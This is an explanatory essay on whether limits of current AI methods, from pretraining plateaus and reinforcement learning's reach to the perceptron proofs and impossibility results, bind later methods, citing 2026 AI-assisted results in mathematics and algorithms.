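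The reports of 2024 were right about OpenAI, but they did not predict well what would happen next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

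Some of the bend in the curve could come from the measurement. The test set is small, OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, which would explain the bend without a sudden change in the pace of research. If so, the plateau was an engineering failure at one company. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures to confirm that pretraining never stopped mattering and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning.

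### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of the progress between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, so it matters whether that training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k for one problem is

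1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 16 | 81% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared several open models with and without reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base version of one model eventually solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others.

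They also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

One objection is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions, so not every success was luck. But in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

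The length and variety of the training matter too. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On tasks the starting model already did well, more training did little to widen the range of problems it could solve, in line with what Yue and colleagues found.

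Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in September 2025. They invented functions that change strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model to apply each one. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training it on worked examples of the same two-function problems did not have this effect. Because the functions were invented, the combinations could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version can do, if the training problems follow a planned progression, called a curriculum.

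Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would solve nearly any problem, as would random typing. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a base model gets each right 5% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve it about 35% of the time. For practical purposes, the model can now do something it couldn't do before, even if one could also say that training only made existing steps more reliable.

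Reinforcement learning is not, in general, limited to what a model can do at the start, as AlphaZero showed when it learned chess from random play. The limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to fairly short training on problems that the base model already had a reasonable chance of solving. A model learns only from attempts that earn some reward, so if all its attempts at a problem fail, it needs easier problems or partial credit to get started. The mathematical results of 2026 do not show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute, because the models behind them had both a much lower pretraining loss and more reinforcement learning than their predecessors.

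### Where recent gains came from

The formula with N and D describes one training method, and developers keep changing their methods. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of those changes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models from different years have usually been tested on different benchmarks, so the researchers assigned each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI, which runs an index based on this method, compares ability with the computing power used in training to see how much less computing power a newer model needs for the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in one year takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and under 3 × 10²⁴ a year after that.

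Patel and Han got a much lower figure from a direct experiment. They trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so together they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

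The two estimates measure different things. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, while the sixfold figure covers whatever raises benchmark scores, including reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's models were tiny by commercial standards, trained with 10¹⁹ operations or fewer, and some improvements help only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. Patel and Han add that much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible at all, which their comparison can't measure.

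Kaplan's figures, which come from inside a company, support the higher estimate. He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, attributes the same view to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵. If that is right, most of the 2026 models used at most five times as much computing power as GPT-4, though Kaplan says that outside estimates of Claude's training have typically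 been too high.

Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling only the computing power speeds up progress by 37%. A company can therefore depend heavily on its chips even if no single training run sets a record.

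Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The change came in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A comment from late 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. One would expect this pattern if each company had a single jump when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to expect the rate to keep doubling.

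Claims that progress is speeding up or stalling also need a scale on which every point means the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. The steps from 127 to 137 and from 139 to 149 on the index are both ten points, but they may not be equally large gains in what a model can do. A curve that bends on one scale could be straight on another. The claim that a model solved a particular problem for the first time doesn't depend on such a scale.

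### What researchers believe

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and about a fifth in corporate research.

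The respondents were volunteers, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. Nor can the survey show how common the view was among AI researchers in general, or among the people who train the largest models. Those people know of unpublished results, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could have meant pretraining alone or could have included the reinforcement learning behind o1, which was a few months old. The question specified no date and no test for general intelligence. A researcher who expected someone to find a better approach and reach general intelligence within five years could still have answered "very unlikely". The 76% figure therefore reflects views on existing methods left unchanged, and those methods have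 changed since.

Expert opinion also changes quickly. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. If a year of news can move the forecast by 13 years, the forecast is weak evidence about where the limits are.

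Surveys show which arguments experts find convincing, and a large majority can show outsiders that a confident company doesn't speak for everyone. But surveys can't establish that a limit exists. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail must have a reason, such as a theorem, an experiment or a trend, and that reason doesn't get stronger in proportion to the number of researchers who share it.

Questions with a date and a definite outcome are more useful because the answers can be checked later. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, began asking a panel of AI experts such questions. Their median forecast gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's models solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

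## Why a limit on one method need not bind the next

The best-known misjudgment about neural networks started from a correct mathematical proof. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and reproduce itself. Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that the kinds of perceptrons people were building could not recognize some very simple patterns.

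### One unit and exclusive-or

A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ can compute it only if four conditions hold.

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
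| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a weight of 1 on each input, a weight of −2 on the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. For inputs 1 and 0, its total is 1, which is above the threshold, so it outputs 1. For inputs 1 and 1, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it correctly outputs 0.

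Minsky and Papert used the same contradiction to show that some perceptrons cannot determine whether a drawing is all in one piece. A drawing might have three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the same line, the remaining line is separate and the drawing is in two pieces. If they go to different lines, the drawing is in one piece, so the problem is exclusive-or again. If every detector in the perceptron covers only a small area, none covers both ends, and the output unit can only add up separate evidence from the left and the right.

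They also proved that computing parity, which extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs, requires at least one detector that takes input from every point of the image.

### The judgment about larger networks

These theorems cover networks in which fixed detectors of limited size feed one trainable unit. Researchers already knew that networks with more trainable layers could compute such functions, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about larger networks, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.

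Minsky and Papert did have some evidence. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and Minsky and Papert reported that the machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder. Making the machines bigger seldom helped much. Critics of language models have since reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles and multiplication.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers to solve problems including exclusive-or. The method works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. In the expanded 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradual adjustment, the kind of training later used for every GPT model,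 would fail to scale up.

In popular accounts, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Historians give it a smaller part, because the decline began earlier. A leading group in California gave up its neural network work in 1966, when its funding ran out, and Rosenblatt never got the large grants he needed. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. He later said the book defined perceptrons so narrowly that Minsky and Papert could prove perceptrons couldn't do anything. Papert told the story as a satirical fairy tale, reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep the research money of "Lord DARPA", named after the US military's research agency. He admitted that part of their motive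 was to stop money going to projects they thought were misguided.

### Ways around a proof

A proof of a limit covers only a stated system with stated resources, so changing either can get around the limit. For example, Liu's *Reading Perceptrons* (2023) explains that the ninth chapter of *Perceptrons* describes a small robot that moves around a picture and works out whether the figure is in one piece, while remembering only two locations at a time. The robot succeeds because it can take many steps in sequence, whereas a perceptron has to answer in one.

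Researchers have got around limits on language models in similar ways.

| What changed | An example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| More steps | GPT-5 could find the parity of long strings once Altabaa and colleagues let it write a chain of thought |
| Training signal | Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning no longer made more mistakes after earlier mistakes |
| Tools or memory | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when its harness kept its reasoning |
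| Many attempts or models together | Voting on each move let GPT-4.1 mini complete a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves |
| Architecture | A recurrent network called DeltaProduct learned to track rearrangements of five objects |

Julien Siems and colleagues published DeltaProduct in February 2025. It can update its stored state several times per token, and each update can swap two stored items. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so four updates per token are enough. A single-layer DeltaProduct network learned to track the cups through a list of rearrangements. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer cannot do this in one forward pass for lists of every length.

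A limit on one component can still matter when a system can't use the workaround. For example, a filter that must approve each word of a live conversation within a few milliseconds has no time to generate a chain of thought, so the bounds on a single forward pass still apply to it.

### Limits that no method escapes

Some limits apply to every method because the input doesn't contain the information needed to find the answer. Suppose a spy shifts each letter of a five-letter word by its own random amount and records the shifts as a secret key. Someone who intercepts the result, "QKVBT", can find a key that turns it into any of the 11,881,376 possible five-letter strings, including "APPLE" and "HOUSE". All the keys are equally likely, so the interceptor learns nothing from the letters about which word the spy sent. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, and it applies to people,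 language models and any future machine. Someone who stole the key could recover the word, because the key supplies the missing information.

Undecidable problems such as the halting problem limit every computer program, but individual cases can still be solved. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers determined which five-state Turing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. Turing's theorem allows this because it rules out only a single program that gives the right answer for machines of every size.

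The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that mathematicians escape such limits. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement, and Penrose held that people can see it is true. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and nobody has shown that people can always tell whether they are, so a person is in no better position than a program that assumes its axioms are consistent.

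### Frogs, grape juice and a moved table

Many claims about language models were specific enough to test on later models. In January 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus published a list of GPT-2's mistakes. When a prompt said that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the number at seventeen. That August Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but almost nothing about the world.

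Current models answer these questions correctly, but that alone is weak evidence of general improvement, because the questions have been on the internet for years and developers could have trained on them. Results on puzzles that developers had never seen, including the ARC-AGI grids, are better evidence.

Yann LeCun made a bolder claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, the object obviously moves with it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as a "GPT-5000". The claim could be clearly tested because it specified the kind of training, the task and the scale. It proved wrong within about a year, when ChatGPT could answer such questions. ChatGPT probably did not get the answer from the podcast, because OpenAI said the training data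 for GPT-3.5, the model behind it, ended in September 2021.

LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn from text only what the text states outright. Few people write that objects move with tables, but many write about plates rattling as someone pushes a trolley, or coffee spilling when a passenger bumps a tray. Learning what such sentences have in common helps a model predict them.

### Whether models can produce new ideas

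In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People have said the same of language models, often because the models learn from existing text. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that current methods were producing models that, like excellent students, could answer questions but would not make real breakthroughs. Mathematical results from 2026 are the strongest evidence against such claims.

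The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026 showing that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A single agent would have needed about a century. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

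There is a dispute over how much of the idea was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

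Their announcement got little attention because, on the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians had long had a good estimate of how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits its error. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the estimate for that range is off by less than about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263. Computers had checked many such cases, but only a proof could cover all numbers.

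*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have yet to extract from the proof most of what they hoped to learn.

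Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the proof. According to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore a good test of whether a model can contribute a new idea, but a poor one of what it can think of by itself.

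### A barrier that was only a conjecture

The clearest case of a discovery by a model is also the most relevant to limits, because it refuted two long-standing hypotheses about what algorithms cannot do. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, 1, 3, 4, 9 the answer is yes, since −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Theorists came to rely on the 3SUM hypothesis, which is that no method takes n²⁻ᵋ steps for any ε above zero. The second hypothesis was similar but concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

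Both hypotheses are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and the shortest-paths problem in about n^2.9995. They state that Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes the hypotheses, and that they then simplified, strengthened and extended it. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but the algorithm has no practical value for now. Ignoring constant factors, the saving reaches a factor of 2 only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

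Theorists had also proved lower bounds for these problems, but only for restricted kinds of programs. One proof shows that 3SUM takes about n² steps for any program that examines the numbers only by testing weighted sums of three at a time. Another shows that the shortest-paths problem takes about n³ steps for programs that only compare the lengths of paths. The new algorithm isn't restricted in either way, because it turns both problems into counting triangles in a network whose links have no lengths, and counts them by multiplying matrices. The proofs are still correct, but as with the perceptron, they apply to a restricted kind of system, and people had guessed that the restriction didn't matter.

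The main ingredient is a modified version of a 1982 matrix multiplication method, which skips calculations the problem doesn't need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. Claude's discovery therefore combined known techniques in a way that leading experts had looked for and missed. Much of human mathematics also proceeds by combining known techniques.

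Theorists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, by proving that a faster method for one of those problems would give one for 3SUM or shortest paths. Those arguments no longer establish that the problems are hard, and some of the same proofs now yield faster algorithms. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, writes that lower bounds that colleagues had planned to teach this semester "have disappeared overnight". Fischer restored them for 19 problems, such as whether a rod can move past a set of obstacles, by relying on a different unproved hypothesis. That hypothesis concerns finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set, and the new technique seems to suit relations among three numbers but not four. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found another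 fast method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

Some of the limits on transformers also depend on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is only slight evidence against this conjecture, because the two concern different questions. But it shows that decades of failed attempts to disprove such a conjecture support it less than many theorists had thought.

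These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce new ideas, if a new idea means a solution that nobody had found. They don't test Wolf's further point, that a great scientist also asks questions nobody has thought to ask, because people posed every one of these problems, most of them long ago.

### Predictions that held

A list of failed predictions makes the sceptics look less accurate than they were. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus correctly predicted that it would still make up facts, reason unreliably and be unsafe to rely on for medical advice. Chatbots were still making false statements in the tests before the 2026 midterm elections.

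Optimists have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years neural networks would obviously outperform them. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

People remember some of these predictions much better than others. The "GPT-5000" claim is memorable because it was so confident and failed so fast, while a correct prediction that chatbots would go on making mistakes gets little attention. Also, a prediction that something will never happen can be refuted at any time but can't be confirmed. A list of refuted "nevers" can therefore only grow, and its length is weak evidence of how often sceptics are right.

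A fairer test is to record all the predictions in advance, with a date for each. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by the next summer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7%, but a Google language model reached 50.3%. On a test of how well image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which remain a weakness of neural networks, they expected 70.4%, and the best result was slightly lower, at 66.6%.

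### The neurosymbolic reply

Marcus has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, such as conventional programs and formal logic, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" this view, because they did better when they could write and run code. By this argument, a model's success in solving the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program would confirm the limit, because the language model could not solve the puzzle alone.

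The argument is partly right. Lean is a symbolic tool, and without it nobody would have reason to trust 17 million lines of proof from a language model. Products such as Codex also depend heavily on conventional software. Marcus recommended combining neural networks with symbolic tools when many researchers expected larger networks to be enough, and the companies did combine them.

But a year before the 2026 proofs, language models had already done well at mathematics without symbolic tools. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal proof languages, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, taking up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours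 per session. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. The limit Marcus described was therefore partly a limit of the models of the time.

His supporters could answer that the models learned from automatically checked answers, or that a chain of thought is a kind of symbolic reasoning. But a broader definition of "symbolic" makes the claim less informative about what a language model can't do. Someone who only wants to know whether a product can do a task doesn't need to settle this question, because the product includes the tools.

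### What a record of escapes can predict

Whether a limit on one method also binds the next depends on why the limit holds. If a model fails because it doesn't retain its earlier reasoning, engineers can give it a memory. If it fails because a program can't check the answers in some field, reinforcement learning needs another source of reward there, and nobody yet knows how good the substitutes will be. Researchers have escaped many supposed limits, but this is poor evidence that they will escape the next one. Nineteenth-century engineers built many machines that experts had called impossible, yet the inventors of perpetual motion machines still failed, because a law of physics rules such machines out.

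A temporary limit can still last long enough to matter. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the paper that made backpropagation popular, and another 26 before a neural network won the main competition in image recognition. GPT models scored close to zero on the first ARC-AGI puzzles for four years. A company that had planned a product in 2020 around the ability to solve such puzzles would probably have run out of money before reasoning models arrived.

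Getting around a limit also takes extra resources. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to multiply two long numbers, which a pocket calculator does at once. More steps take more time, voting requires extra requests, and a tool has to exist before a model can use it. A limit on one method may therefore remain in the next as a need for more time, computation or tools.

### The bitter lesson and its author's doubts

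Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general argument for expecting limits to be overcome. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he observed that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that simpler methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these programs in the long run. The lesson is bitter because it makes much of the researchers' work unnecessary. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat those built on expert knowledge, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

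Fifty years earlier, Minsky and Papert had written that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". Sutton's view is closer to this than it looks. His favoured methods also have structure, since somebody has to design the network and the way it learns, but he objects to building in what people already know about chess or grammar.

Sutton doubts that GPT-3 and its successors prove the bitter lesson, although many people think they do because the models improved so much with more computing power. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also objected that they have no real goals and don't learn from experience during ordinary use. He sees training on human text as another way of building in human knowledge, so he expects systems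 that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

The proofs of 2026 count against the idea that language models can only imitate people, and the reinforcement learning that helped produce those proofs is a step in the direction Sutton recommends. His objection about learning during use still largely holds, because what a GPT model learns then lasts only in the notes and records that its harness saves.
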